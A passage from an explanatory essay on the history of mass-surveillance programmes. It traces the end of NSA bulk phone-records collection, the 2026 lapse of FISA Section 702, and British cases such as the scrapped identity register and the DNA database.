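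The NSA searched for just under 300 seeds in 2012. Late that year the court allowed it to run the searches automatically and keep the results in a separate database called the "corporate store". Analysts could search this database for any valid foreign intelligence purpose, without suspecting anyone of terrorism. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board estimated that it would contain records involving more than 120 million numbers. That is probably too high, because it assumes that no two searches produce the same numbers, and many people phone the same banks and airlines. But even if the true figure was much lower, the rule about seeds protected far fewer people than it seemed to.

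### From the leak to the ban

On 5 June 2013, The Guardian published the court order to Verizon that Snowden had leaked. *Examining the Anomalies, Explaining the Value* (Landau and Lubin, 2020) reports that the intelligence agencies had largely not expected the strong public reaction.

Section 215 had a sunset clause from the start, but Congress had twice postponed its expiry while the programme was running. When Congress debated the law in 2005 and 2006, nobody said publicly that the government planned to use it to collect the whole country's phone records. The sunset clause forced Congress to vote, but the vote could not be an informed one until the public knew about the programme.

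The leak also made it easier to sue. The plaintiffs in the case over the Army's files had lost because they could not show harm, but the ACLU was a Verizon customer and could now point to an order covering its own calls. It sued six days after The Guardian's article.

In January 2014 a majority of the oversight board concluded that the programme was illegal, for four reasons. The records had no connection to any particular FBI investigation when the NSA collected them. Calling every record in the country "relevant" made the word meaningless. The law covered records that a company already had, not a daily supply of new ones. And it allowed the FBI, not the NSA, to obtain records. Two of the five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, disagreed with the legal conclusion and the recommendation to end the programme.

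The board, which had access to classified documents, also asked whether the programme worked. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation. In seven years the records had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. The programme could also show that a foreign plot had no American links, which saved investigators time, but the board thought these benefits too small to justify collecting everyone's records. It found no deliberate abuse, but it did find several breaches of the rules, which it blamed on the system's size and complexity.

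Obama met the board on 8 January, before it published its report. On 17 January he limited searches to two hops and required the FISA court to approve each seed, except in an emergency. If each number has 75 contacts, dropping the third hop cuts the numbers a search can reach from more than 420,000 to about 5,700. But the NSA kept collecting the same records, and a later president could have restored the third hop.

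On 7 May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled in the ACLU's case that Congress had never authorised bulk collection under Section 215. The judges did not order the NSA to stop, because the law was due to expire on 1 June and Congress was already debating what to do. According to the ACLU's *NSA, Unplugged*, Republicans and Democrats together blocked an attempt to renew Section 215 unchanged. The section lapsed for a day, and on 2 June Obama signed the USA Freedom Act, which restored it but banned its use for bulk collection after a 180-day transition. The FISA court let the NSA resume the collection for that period, and it stopped for good on 28 November 2015.

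Without Snowden, Congress would probably have renewed Section 215 in 2015 as it had before. But the programme survived for almost two and a half years after he exposed it, through a critical report, a presidential speech and several bills. Because the law had an expiry date, opponents only had to block a renewal, and the appeals court's ruling three weeks before the deadline made it harder to argue for renewing the law unchanged.

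### The replacement programme

*The History and Future of Mass Metadata Surveillance*, by POGO, a group that investigates government misconduct, describes the new programme as a concession to win the intelligence agencies' support for the law containing the ban. The programme still followed contacts from one number to the next but left the database with the phone companies, as WAMC's *NSA Ends Sept. 11th-Era Surveillance Program* (2015) reported.

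The NSA now needed a court order for a specific number or other identifier that it reasonably suspected was linked to international terrorism. The phone companies searched their own records and returned those of calls to and from that number. The NSA then gave them the numbers it had found, and the companies returned the call records for those too. An order could last up to 180 days, during which the companies kept sending new records. The bulk programme had missed many mobile calls, but the companies now had to search both mobile and landline records, so the replacement reached further in that respect.

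In 2018 the FISA court issued 14 such orders, aimed at 11 targets. They produced more than 434 million records involving about 19 million phone numbers. The arithmetic is easier to follow for an average order:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers per order | 19 million ÷ 14 | About 1.36 million |
| Contacts at each hop that would produce this | Square root of 1.36 million | About 1,165 |
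| Records per number | 434 million ÷ 19 million | About 23 |
| Records per order | 1.36 million × 23 | About 31 million |

Few people phone more than a thousand different numbers. Some targets may have used many phones, or some chains may have passed through businesses with thousands of callers. According to FCW, a trade publication on government technology, the count of records also includes duplicates, for instance when two companies report the same call. The total was still tiny compared with what the bulk programme had collected. But nearly all of the 19 million numbers collected for the 11 targets must have belonged to people nobody suspected of anything.

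### Errors and closure

Early in 2018 NSA analysts noticed that some companies had sent records that the agency had no authority to receive. The privacy advocate Greg Nojeim explained to FCW that the design of the searches made such mistakes hard to contain. If a company wrongly reported that a suspect had phoned a stranger, the NSA would then request the stranger's contacts, and that one false record would bring in 75 or more people.

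The NSA could not separate the good records from the bad, so in May 2018 it began deleting everything it had obtained under the programme since 2015. It believed it had fixed the cause, but in October it discovered another batch of records it should not have had. It suspended the programme in early 2019. In August Daniel Coats, the director of national intelligence, told four senators in a letter that the NSA had stopped the programme and deleted its records, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which quoted the letter. The agency also decommissioned the equipment that had received the data, according to *Statement of Chairman Adam Klein*, which is attached to the board's 2020 report on the programme.

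That report, published in February 2020, put the cost at more than $100 million. In return the NSA had produced 15 intelligence reports. According to Setzer (2020), in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report*, only two of them gave the FBI information it did not already have. One led agents to check a person and take no further action, and the other led to a foreign intelligence investigation.

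The NSA itself had judged that the programme was not worth its cost and its errors. The low count alone would not have shown this, because a single good lead can justify a lot of spending in counterterrorism. Although the government had already switched the system off, the Trump administration asked Congress to renew the authority permanently in case it became useful later, much as we would expect under the ratchet hypothesis.

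Congress did not grant the request. Section 215 was due to expire in December 2019, and a short-term funding measure extended it to 15 March 2020. The House and the Senate then passed different versions of a longer renewal but never agreed on one. They disagreed mostly about other parts of FISA, and both versions would have abolished the phone-records programme. Section 215 therefore expired, leaving the FBI with a narrower power from 1998. That power covers only four types of business, such as car rental firms and common carriers, and requires specific facts suggesting that the person concerned is a foreign power or its agent. The FBI may still use Section 215 in investigations that began before it expired.

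The digital rights group EFF concluded that the expiry had removed any legal authority to restart the programme. Congress could pass a new law, but its supporters would have to argue for it in public, and the programme's record would not help their case.

| Part | Bulk programme | Replacement programme |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Banned from November 2015 | Expired in March 2020 |
| Organisation and staff | The NSA remained | The NSA remained |
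| Collection equipment | Daily deliveries from the companies stopped | Decommissioned |
| Stored data | Kept only for lawsuits, to be destroyed afterwards | Deleted |
| Tools for analysis | Contact chaining continued in the replacement | Contact chaining remains possible with other data |

Lawsuits against surveillance can delay the destruction of the data it collected, as happened with the bulk programme. People suing the NSA needed proof of what it had collected, so courts ordered the agency to preserve the records. *Minimization Procedures Applicable to the Retention of Bulk Metadata*, a notice published by the US intelligence agencies, states that analysts lost access on 28 November 2015. Technicians could use the data until the end of February 2016 to check that the replacement programme worked, and after that only to check that the data was still intact. Once the courts lift their orders,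 the government must promptly destroy the data, but it may keep intelligence reports based on the records and the search results behind those reports.

The replacement was a successor to the bulk programme, because the NSA used it to collect the same type of data for the same purpose, though about far fewer people. It ended too, and more than six years later the NSA is not known to have another programme that requires American phone companies to supply call records on this scale.

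### The email programme that ended in 2011

Bush's 2001 order also covered data about emails, such as the sender, the recipients and the time. In March 2004 he stopped that collection after Justice Department lawyers questioned its legality. Four months later the FISA court allowed the NSA to resume it, under a part of FISA written for devices that record which numbers a telephone dials. Email searches could go only two hops from the starting address. The government argued that searches in the phone programme should go a third hop because phones do not receive spam, which links one email sender to millions of strangers.

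The NSA closed the email programme in December 2011, a year and a half before Snowden's leak, and erased the data. Its director had ordered a review, which found that the programme no longer met the agency's expectations, according to a government release, *Newly Declassified Documents Regarding the Now-Discontinued NSA Bulk Electronic Communications Metadata*. Wyden and Udall gave more credit to oversight in *Wyden, Udall Statement on the Disclosure of Bulk Email Records Collection Program*. Both senators sat on the intelligence committee and had spent much of 2011 asking officials for evidence that the programme worked. The officials could not provide it. A document prepared for Congress in 2009 had called the email and phone programmes "a vital capability", as Wyden later pointed out.

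This seems to be a rare case of secret oversight closing a surveillance programme without public pressure. But the NSA had less to lose than it appeared. *File Says N.S.A. Found Way to Replace Email Program* (Savage, 2015), drawing on documents released that year, reported that the agency had found a "functional equivalent". It could still analyse whom Americans emailed, with less supervision by the FISA court and without collecting the data in bulk from American companies. A sworn statement by an NSA official, quoted in emptywheel's *An Unclassified Statement About Where NSA’s Internet Dragnet Went*, names two of the legal authorities it could use instead: Section 702, which permits surveillance of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies, and Executive Order 12333, a Reagan-era presidential directive that governs most interception overseas.

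The two explanations are compatible, because a programme with strict rules and few results becomes easy to give up once the same analysis is possible elsewhere. The email programme's legal arrangement and database ended, but its function continued.

### The drug agency's phone records

In a secret programme that began in 1992, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) collected logs of virtually all calls from the United States to as many as 116 countries that it linked to drug trafficking, according to a USA Today investigation summarised by The Intercept (2015). It used administrative subpoenas, which are demands for records that it can issue without a judge. The ABA Journal's *DEA tracked billions of international phone calls in 'blueprint' for NSA program* quotes a former official who admitted to USA Today that "we knew we were stretching the definition" of the agency's powers.

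Attorney General Eric Holder, who had helped to approve the collection in the 1990s, ended it in 2013 after Snowden's leak, although the leaked documents that caused the uproar concerned a different agency. Daily Kos' *USA Today Reports on Pre-9/11 Bulk Phone Record Program* reproduces the newspaper's explanation that a similar database for drug cases would have undermined the Justice Department's defence of the NSA's phone programme in court. The department was arguing that the NSA programme served national security, not ordinary policing. It told Fox News, in *US kept secret records of Americans’ international phone calls*, that it had deleted all the data.

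The DEA soon had a substitute. *A Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration’s Use of Administrative Subpoenas* (2019), by the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, describes how, from 2014, the DEA sent phone companies subpoenas that listed many suspect numbers at once, and the companies searched their own records. Congress chose a similar arrangement for the NSA a year later, but the DEA's did not involve a court. The inspector general found the safeguards too weak. Staff typically accepted a single vague sentence as the reason for a request, and the forms did not require them to certify that the request concerned drugs.

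The same review uncovered a smaller programme in which the DEA had collected the names of everyone who bought a certain product from selected sellers. The DEA stopped the programme in 2013, after the inspector general began asking questions. Six years later, tens of thousands of purchase records were still on the agency's servers, and the agency had no plan to dispose of them.

### Other ways to get the data

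The USA Freedom Act left the phone records with the phone companies instead of the NSA. The companies keep call records for their own purposes, and federal rules require them to keep those used for billing long-distance calls for at least 18 months. The police and the FBI can still request particular people's records with subpoenas and other orders.

A government may not need its own database of phone records if it can use a company's. Under the Hemisphere programme, which began in 2007, AT&T searched billions of its call records for the DEA and other agencies in exchange for payment. Because so many calls pass through AT&T's network, the records included other companies' customers. The Intercept's *DEA Insiders Warned About Legality of Phone Tracking Program* (2025) reports that agents could get results within hours without a court order, including the contacts of a suspect's contacts. AT&T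 could also look for the new number of someone who had thrown away a phone. The FBI suspended its own access in August 2010 because of concerns about the programme, but later resumed it with limits.

Hemisphere, like the NSA's programme, gave investigators access to huge numbers of Americans' call records. The New York Times exposed it in September 2013, three months after Snowden's first leak. Unlike the NSA's programme, it continued for another decade, under the name "Data Analytical Services". In September 2024 the Biden administration told Senator Wyden's office that it had stopped funding Hemisphere. Hemisphere probably lasted longer because it had no expiry date to force a vote, and because officials could truthfully say that each request named a target and that the government held no bulk database.

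Agencies also share data. The DEA could search ICREACH, a system the NSA designed to handle two to five billion new records a day about calls, emails and other messages. The Intercept noted in 2015 that most of these records came from overseas interception under Executive Order 12333, which neither Holder's decision nor the USA Freedom Act affected. Such data can include Americans' international communications, but it is a poor substitute for records of local calls.

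Agencies can also sometimes buy information that they would need a court order to demand. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act, written in 1986, restricts what phone and internet companies may give the government, but it does not cover data brokers, which collect personal information from apps, advertisers and other sources and sell it. In a letter that Wyden published in January 2024, the NSA's director confirmed that the agency bought records of internet connections, including connections between computers inside the United States. The records show which computers communicated and when, but not what they sent. The director added that the agency did not buy location data from phones known to be in the country.

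EFF calls such purchases a "backdoor" that Congress needs to close. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop intelligence agencies and the police from buying data they would otherwise need a court's permission to obtain, but the Senate did not pass it that year. There is no public evidence that the NSA has used purchases to rebuild its phone database. But purchases require no new surveillance law, so no sunset clause or renewal vote would draw attention to them.

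## Section 702: a surveillance law that lapsed while collection went on

The NSA was able to close its bulk email programme in 2011 partly because Section 702 of FISA gave it another way to study Americans' contacts with people abroad. Congress passed Section 702 in 2008, renewed it twice for several years at a time after Snowden's leak, and let it expire on 12 June 2026. Collection continued because a transition clause keeps existing court approvals in force until they run out in March 2027.

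### How Section 702 works

Section 702 grew out of the warrantless interception that President Bush ordered in 2001. After the press exposed it in 2005, the government asked the FISA court to approve it. The court agreed in January 2007 but four months later insisted on approving each target itself, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). The administration complained that this took too many resources and left an "intelligence gap". Congress passed a temporary law in August 2007 and Section 702 in July 2008.

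Under Section 702, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the FISA court a yearly certification that sets out how the agencies will choose targets, protect information about Americans and search what they collect. The court can demand corrections or approve the certification for up to a year. The government then sends directives to phone, email and cloud companies, which must hand over the targets' communications or challenge the directive in the same court. The agencies choose individual targets without a judge's approval and specify the phone numbers or email addresses those targets use.

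Under Section 702, the agencies may target only foreigners they reasonably believe to be outside the United States, and only to collect foreign intelligence. That includes information about terrorism and spying, but also about the conduct of foreign affairs, so an official in a friendly country's trade ministry could be a target without being suspected of wrongdoing. The agencies may not target Americans, but they collect Americans' communications with targets. If a student in Ohio emails an uncle in Cairo who is a target, the NSA can collect her emails to him. Officials call this "incidental collection", and nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many Americans it affects.

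The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to official figures cited in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The first such count, for 2013, was 89,138, so the number has almost quadrupled since Snowden's leak. If each target in 2025 exchanged messages with just 20 other people, the agencies would hold communications from up to seven million people whom nobody had selected. Section 702 therefore counts as mass surveillance, even though it works differently from the phone-records programme. Analysts select every Section 702 target, so intelligence officials can fairly say that it is not bulk collection.

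### Searches for Americans

Once the messages are in a database, the FBI can search them for an American's name, phone number or email address without a warrant. Critics call this a "backdoor search" because the FBI would have needed a court order to collect the same person's messages directly. The government replies that it has already collected the messages lawfully and that looking through them is not a new search.

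A FISA court opinion released in 2023 gave critics some of their best evidence. It showed that FBI staff had searched Section 702 data for information on 133 people arrested around the time of the 2020 protests over the killing of George Floyd, and on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

By its own count, the FBI searched for Americans 119,383 times in 2022 and 7,413 times in 2025, a fall of 94 per cent. The number was lowest in 2024, at 5,518, and rose by about a third the next year, though the intelligence director's office wrote that it had "slightly increased".

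Congress wrote tighter rules for these searches into law in April 2024, but much of the decline came earlier, and the count was already down to about 57,000 in 2023. The FBI had changed its software in 2021 so that searches left out Section 702 data unless the user chose to include it, and had begun requiring a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. The change in default settings may have protected more people than the new law did. But a later FBI director could have reversed the internal rules, as later attorneys general did with Levi's guidelines, and the 2024 law makes that harder.

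### Reforms and renewals after 2013

In 2017 the NSA also gave up "about" collection, which gathered messages that mentioned a target's email address but were not to or from the target. If one American emailed another a foreign target's address, for example, the NSA could collect that email even though neither American was a target. It found these messages by filtering traffic on the internet's main cables with the help of the companies that run them. It also used this filtering to collect messages to or from targets, and it got other messages from companies such as Google and Microsoft.

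In late 2016 the NSA told the FISA court that its analysts had repeatedly broken the rules against searching this material for Americans. The court put off approving the yearly certification, and in spring 2017 the NSA stopped "about" collection. In January 2018 Congress required the agencies to give its committees 30 days' notice before resuming the practice, except in an emergency, and in 2024 it banned the practice. The court probably had more influence than public opinion, because the NSA needed the court's approval every year.

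Congress never made Section 702 permanent, so it had to keep voting on it:

| When Congress acted | What it did | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | Created Section 702 | End of 2012 |
| December 2012 | Renewed it unchanged | End of 2017 |
| January 2018 | Renewed it and required rules for searches | End of 2023 |
| December 2023 | Extended it in the annual defence bill | 19 April 2024 |
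| April 2024 | Renewed it with many changes | 20 April 2026 |
| April 2026 | Extended it twice for short periods | 12 June 2026 |

The 2024 law restricted Section 702 in some ways and widened it in others. With few exceptions, FBI staff now need approval from a supervisor or lawyer before they search the collected data for information about an American, and from the deputy director before they search for politicians or journalists. They can no longer search for Americans solely to find evidence of a crime, again with limited exceptions. But the law added international drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence, and it extended the duty to cooperate to almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, except places such as homes, hotels and restaurants.

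An amendment requiring a warrant for searches about Americans failed in the House of Representatives on a tie, 212 votes to 212. The law's new expiry date was only two years away.

### Britain's response to the same leak

Snowden's documents also showed that GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, was copying huge amounts of traffic from the fibre-optic cables that land in the country. It relied on a law from 2000 whose wording gave ordinary readers little idea that it could be used this way.

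Parliament responded by keeping the powers and describing them openly in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. The Act lets the intelligence agencies intercept communications and obtain communications data in bulk, hack equipment on a large scale, and hold large sets of personal data, mostly about people of no interest to them. A minister issues each bulk interception warrant, and a senior judge must approve it before it takes effect, an arrangement known as the "double lock". The warrant lasts six months, and the minister can renew it with a judge's approval.

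Privacy groups and journalists had meanwhile challenged the older system at the European Court of Human Rights. In May 2021 the court's Grand Chamber ruled in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* that the system had violated the rights to privacy and free expression. The court found three main faults in Britain's bulk interception of communications: ministers had authorised it without independent approval, warrant applications had not described the categories of search terms, and staff had not needed prior approval to use terms linked to a particular person. But the judges held that a state may intercept communications in bulk if it has strong enough safeguards at every stage. One dissenting judge wrote that the court had opened the gates to an electronic "Big Brother" in Europe.

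The ruling did not force Britain to stop, because the 2016 Act had already introduced approval by judges. Parliament amended the Act in 2024, partly to loosen the rules for datasets in which people have little expectation of privacy. The same leak had very different results in the two countries. The 2016 Act has no expiry date, so British opponents of bulk interception would need a majority to repeal it, whereas American opponents of Section 702 only had to prevent a majority from renewing it.

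### How Congress let the law lapse

Members of both parties demanded a warrant requirement. Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, said, "It's important to get the warrant requirement," in Bloomberg Government's *Embattled US Spy Law Up for Renewal Revives Call for Warrants* (2025).

Disputes among Republicans kept the House from agreeing on a long renewal before the April deadline, so Congress passed a short extension. Later that month the House voted to renew Section 702 for three years. But the bill also banned the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital currency, which made it harder to pass in the Senate, according to Nextgov's *House passes 3-year FISA 702 extension* (2026).

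Congress then settled for another extension, of 45 days. In return, Senator Wyden got the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee to press for the release of a secret FISA court opinion within 15 days, according to Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026). The government had still not published the court's order by early December.

By June senators had worked out a bipartisan deal, but President Trump then chose Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte was a housing finance official who had referred several of Trump's opponents to the Justice Department over alleged mortgage fraud. The director is one of the two officials who certify Section 702 surveillance to the court. Seven Republican senators voted to block debate on the deal (Bullis, 2026, *FISA spy tool to lapse June 12 unless deal can get done*). ABC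 News' *Republican senators warn surveillance program may lapse after Trump intel pick backlash* (2026) attributed the failure to opposition to Pulte in both parties.

On 11 June the House voted on a three-week extension. The appointment had pushed centrist Democrats, including the party's House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, to campaign against it (Sledge, *Hakeem Jeffries Finally Finds a Spine*, 2026). The extension failed, and members left for a recess (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026). Section 702 expired on 12 June.

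Congress would probably have renewed the law in some form if Pulte had not been appointed. The dispute over warrants had made the majority for renewal unreliable, but that dispute was years old, and Congress had always renewed the law before. In June, however, many Democrats who accepted the surveillance in principle did not trust Pulte to help run it. Snowden had warned about what a future leader could do with an existing system, and legislators acted on a similar concern before anyone had shown that Pulte had misused the power.

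### Why collection did not stop

Under the transition clause, court approvals and directives to companies that were in force when the law lapsed stay valid until they expire. The FISA court approved a one-year certification in March 2026, a month before the law was first due to expire. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, calculates that collection can therefore continue until 17 March 2027.

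The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains why companies would find it difficult to refuse to cooperate once the law had lapsed. Some commentators thought companies might refuse for fear that customers would sue them, but the clause preserves the companies' protection from lawsuits as well as their duties. A company can still challenge a directive in the FISA court, but the court can order it to comply and hold it in contempt if it does not. In 2008, after the temporary law of 2007 had expired, the court ruled that it could still enforce the old directives.

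So far, the lapse has affected only one of the system's five parts, the legal authority, and even that has not fully ended. The government can still add targets under the existing certification, and the NSA has kept its staff, equipment and software. The repeal did not order the agencies to delete what they had collected, and the FBI can still search it for Americans under the existing rules. Because collection has continued, six months without an obvious intelligence failure does not show whether the United States can do without Section 702.

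The clause may also have made the lapse possible. Legislators knew that the agencies would lose nothing for nine months, so in June they could vote against an extension with less fear of blame for a later attack. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) noted that lawmakers had long warned of the dangers of a lapse but that people disagreed about what it would mean.

If Congress does nothing before the certification ends, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target whose messages it wants to collect from American companies, under the probable-cause test of the 1978 law. The FISA court issued well over 1,000 such orders in some years of the 2010s, but even that rate would cover only a small fraction of the present targets. The NSA could still intercept communications overseas under Executive Order 12333.

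On 6 June two Republican committee chairs, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies list the targets they might lose, look for other ways to monitor them and, "if necessary", draft an executive order to fill the gap. Such an order would put part of the programme back on the president's authority alone, as in 2001. It would probably face a legal challenge, because FISA generally requires the government to follow its procedures when it carries out such surveillance inside the United States.

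### The fight over renewal

Supporters mainly argue that the intelligence is irreplaceable. House Speaker Mike Johnson credited Section 702 with nearly two-thirds of the president's daily intelligence in a statement after the June vote (*Speaker Johnson*, 2026). Three senior officials, including the attorney general and the head of the CIA, warned Congress in a November letter that a delay would endanger lives at home and troops abroad.

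The two-thirds figure measures how much the agencies use Section 702, but not how much they would lose without it, since other sources might supply some of the same information. Still, the case for Section 702 is much stronger than for the phone-records programme. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found hardly any benefit from collecting phone records, but concluded in both 2014 and 2023 that Section 702 was valuable.

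Johnson also described it as "used solely to spy on foreign adversaries", which leaves out the searches for Americans. Most opponents in Congress want to keep the foreign surveillance but require FBI agents to persuade a judge before reading an American's private messages. Courts disagree about whether the Constitution already requires this. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* cites a 2019 federal appeals court opinion and a December 2024 district court ruling that support the argument that it does, but the FISA court has rejected that argument.

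Opponents of a warrant rule say it would slow urgent investigations. They also say that an agent may need to search before there is enough evidence for a warrant, or may be looking for the victim of a foreign cyberattack rather than a suspect. These objections are reasonable, but exceptions for emergencies and for people who consent could address some of them. The FBI's searches for Americans also fell from about 330 a day in 2022 to about 20 a day in 2025, so judges could now review them much more easily. Opponents can use the same figures to argue that the existing rules are working and that a warrant is no longer needed.

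As an alternative, the Senate's renewal bill offered approval by an FBI lawyer, records of sensitive searches and twice-yearly reviews by an inspector general. The Senate Republican leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026) also listed among the bill's reforms a ban on targeting Americans without a court order, but Section 702 has always prohibited targeting Americans. Even a warrant rule would not protect foreigners, who are the only official targets.

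The November 2026 midterms made the timing more important, because Democrats won both chambers and take control in January. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, supports Section 702 and is in line to chair the committee. He still wants the outgoing Congress to renew it, because after January "it's going to be a very different 702", as quoted by Baratta (2026) in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. Mark Warner, his Senate counterpart, also wants a renewal this year. Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms and said he had never felt so close to winning them, according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*.

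Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, has said the plan is to attach the renewal to the defence bill. Congress passes that bill every year, and few members want to vote against all of it because of one provision. Congress extended Section 702 this way in December 2023, when the defence bill included a four-month extension and the House approved the bill by 310 votes to 118 (The Record's *Debate over US surveillance powers pushed into 2024* (2023)).

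More than 25 civil society groups, including the EFF, objected on 12 November that adding the renewal to a must-pass bill during final negotiations would deny Congress a proper debate. They want a warrant requirement and an end to government purchases of personal data from brokers. Guariglia (2026) repeated the EFF's case a week later in *Mass Surveillance Is Too Important to Shove into Must-Pass Bill*. By 7 December, dozens of House members from both parties were also asking their leaders for a separate vote, according to Common Dreams' *Lawmakers Warn Against Warrantless Spying Powers Attached to Any Must-Pass Bills* (2026).

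It was still unclear the next day whether the defence bill would include an extension. The House Armed Services Committee's page on the bill, *FY27 NDAA Resources*, listed only the House version, which suggests that the two chambers had not yet published a final text. If that text leaves out Section 702 and no separate bill passes in December, the new Congress will have about ten weeks to act before the certification expires.

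## Europe: an identity register, DNA profiles and a data retention law

Legislatures and courts in Europe have sometimes gone further than Congress, which did not order the agencies to delete anything they had collected when Section 702 lapsed. In 2011 the British government shredded the hard drives of its new identity register, and by the end of 2013 it had deleted more than 1.7 million DNA profiles, mainly of people without convictions. In 2014 the European Union's highest court annulled a law that made companies store records of everyone's calls and emails. Published laws set out the rules for all three, so opponents did not need a leak to learn about them.

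### The register behind the identity card

Britain abolished its wartime identity cards in 1952. Tony Blair proposed new ones after the September 2001 attacks. Parliament passed the Identity Cards Act in 2006 after what Mathieson, a journalist who covered the scheme, calls "a huge struggle" between its two houses.

Privacy campaigners worried more about the National Identity Register, the database behind the card, than about the card itself. The Act listed about 50 kinds of information the register could hold, including a person's fingerprints, photograph, past addresses, and passport and national insurance numbers. The register would also have logged each time an organisation checked someone's entry. Over the years, that log could have shown where a person banked, worked and claimed benefits.

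Ministers could make registration a condition of getting a passport, so most adults would have joined by renewing theirs. Anyone who failed to report a change of address risked a penalty of up to £1,000. In 2006 the government expected the scheme to cost £5.4 billion over ten years. Researchers at the London School of Economics had estimated between £10.6 billion and £19.2 billion.

British citizens could buy the first identity cards in late 2009, for £30, starting in Manchester. The Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats both promised in their 2010 election manifestos to scrap the scheme, then formed a coalition after the election. In *Identity cards are to be scrapped*, the Home Office announced that the new government's first bill would abolish the cards, and that they would be gone within 100 days. Parliament did not pass it until 21 December. *ID cards consigned to history* reports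 that the Identity Documents Act 2010 gave the government one month to cancel the cards and two months to destroy the register.

The government met both deadlines. According to *ID card database destroyed*, contractors wiped and shredded about 500 hard disk drives and 100 backup tapes, which held the details of 15,000 people, and were going to burn the remains. In February 2011 Damian Green, the responsible minister, fed some of the drives into the shredder himself, at an event that Mathieson, who watched, found surreal.

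A ministerial statement, *Cancellation of the ID card scheme*, put the cost of decommissioning the systems and destroying the data at £375,000. Ending or changing the suppliers' contracts cost another £2.253 million. The total, about £2.6 million or £175 per cardholder, was about 1% of the roughly £250 million the government had already spent on developing the scheme.

The register was easy to end because it had barely started. No bank, hospital or employer relied on it, and only 15,000 people had cards, for which the government did not refund the £30 they had paid. If 40 million people had been enrolled, the government would have had to give banks, hospitals and employers another way to check identities. Because the register was so new, few officials had built careers around it and nobody could point to crimes it had solved, so it lacked much of the support that usually protects such a system.

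Green said he was ending the scheme on principle, not to save money, according to SecureIDNews' *UK immigration minister destroys remaining identity hard drives* (2011). But he kept the biometric residence permit, a similar card for foreigners that also required fingerprints. The coalition therefore abolished the register for citizens, who could vote, while migrants stayed in a comparable system. Little else survived except the agency that had run the register, which continued to issue passports, and the offences concerning false identity documents, which the 2010 Act kept.

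### The plan of 2025

On 26 September 2025 Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced a national digital identity scheme. According to Lewis Silkin's *UK government opens consultation on digital ID scheme* (2026), it was meant to combat illegal working and make public services easier to use. From July 2029 at the latest, everyone starting a job would have needed the digital ID.

Nearly three million people signed a petition against the UK government's digital ID plan. Polls cited in Computing's *Government backtracks on digital ID* found that 58 per cent of the public supported physical identity cards, but only 27 to 38 per cent supported digital ones. The government dropped the compulsory element in January 2026. It still went ahead with a voluntary version and included a Digital Access to Services Bill in that year's King's Speech, as Computer Weekly reported.

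In July Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister and cancelled the scheme. SC Media's *UK government scraps controversial digital ID card scheme* (2026) gives its projected cost as £1.8 billion over three years. New Vision's *UK's next PM scraps digital ID scheme* (2026) reports that Burnham's spokesperson spoke about money, not surveillance, and said the resources would go to things like the cost of living. Employers must still check that new staff have the right to work.

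The idea of a national identity scheme thus came back after about 15 years, but without the register. Parts of the digital plan are still growing by other routes, though none of them amounts to a central register of fingerprints and addresses. Some 12 million people had already joined GOV.UK One Login, the government sign-in service on which the voluntary scheme was to be based. In September, *UK lawmakers grapple with divide between working digital ID sector, future plans* (Burt, 2026) reported that identity checks by certified private companies were close to becoming mandatory and that debate continued over a government digital wallet.

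Campaigners had warned in Statewatch's *Joint briefing on the “do not introduce digital ID cards” parliamentary petition* that legal limits on a digital ID would not durably prevent wider use once the system existed, because Parliament can change any British law with a simple Act. Parliament could also reverse the law that abolished the register. But because the government had destroyed the database as well, Starmer could not revive it with a vote. He needed a new system, and its price became one of the arguments against it.

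### DNA from people who were never convicted

The identity register had hardly any users, but the police used the National DNA Database, which began in 1995, every day. An officer swabs the inside of a suspect's cheek, and a laboratory turns the sample into a profile, a row of numbers describing a few short stretches of DNA. A computer compares the profile with those from crime scenes. The profile reveals little else about a person, except possibly who their relatives are, but the sample contains their whole genome. Laboratories used to keep the samples in freezers.

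At first the police had to destroy both the profile and the sample if a court acquitted the suspect or prosecutors dropped the case. Parliament removed that duty in 2001. From 2004 the police could take DNA from anyone they arrested for a recordable offence, which covers nearly every offence that can lead to prison, and keep it indefinitely. The database is a borderline case of mass surveillance because everyone sampled on arrest had once been a suspect. But the police kept comparing the profiles of people they no longer suspected of anything with DNA traces from each new crime.

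Two people from Sheffield challenged this. One, known as S, was 11 when the police arrested him for attempted robbery, and a court acquitted him. The other, Michael Marper, was accused of harassing his partner, but the couple reconciled and prosecutors dropped the case. The police refused to destroy their DNA and fingerprints, and Britain's highest court sided with the police in 2004.

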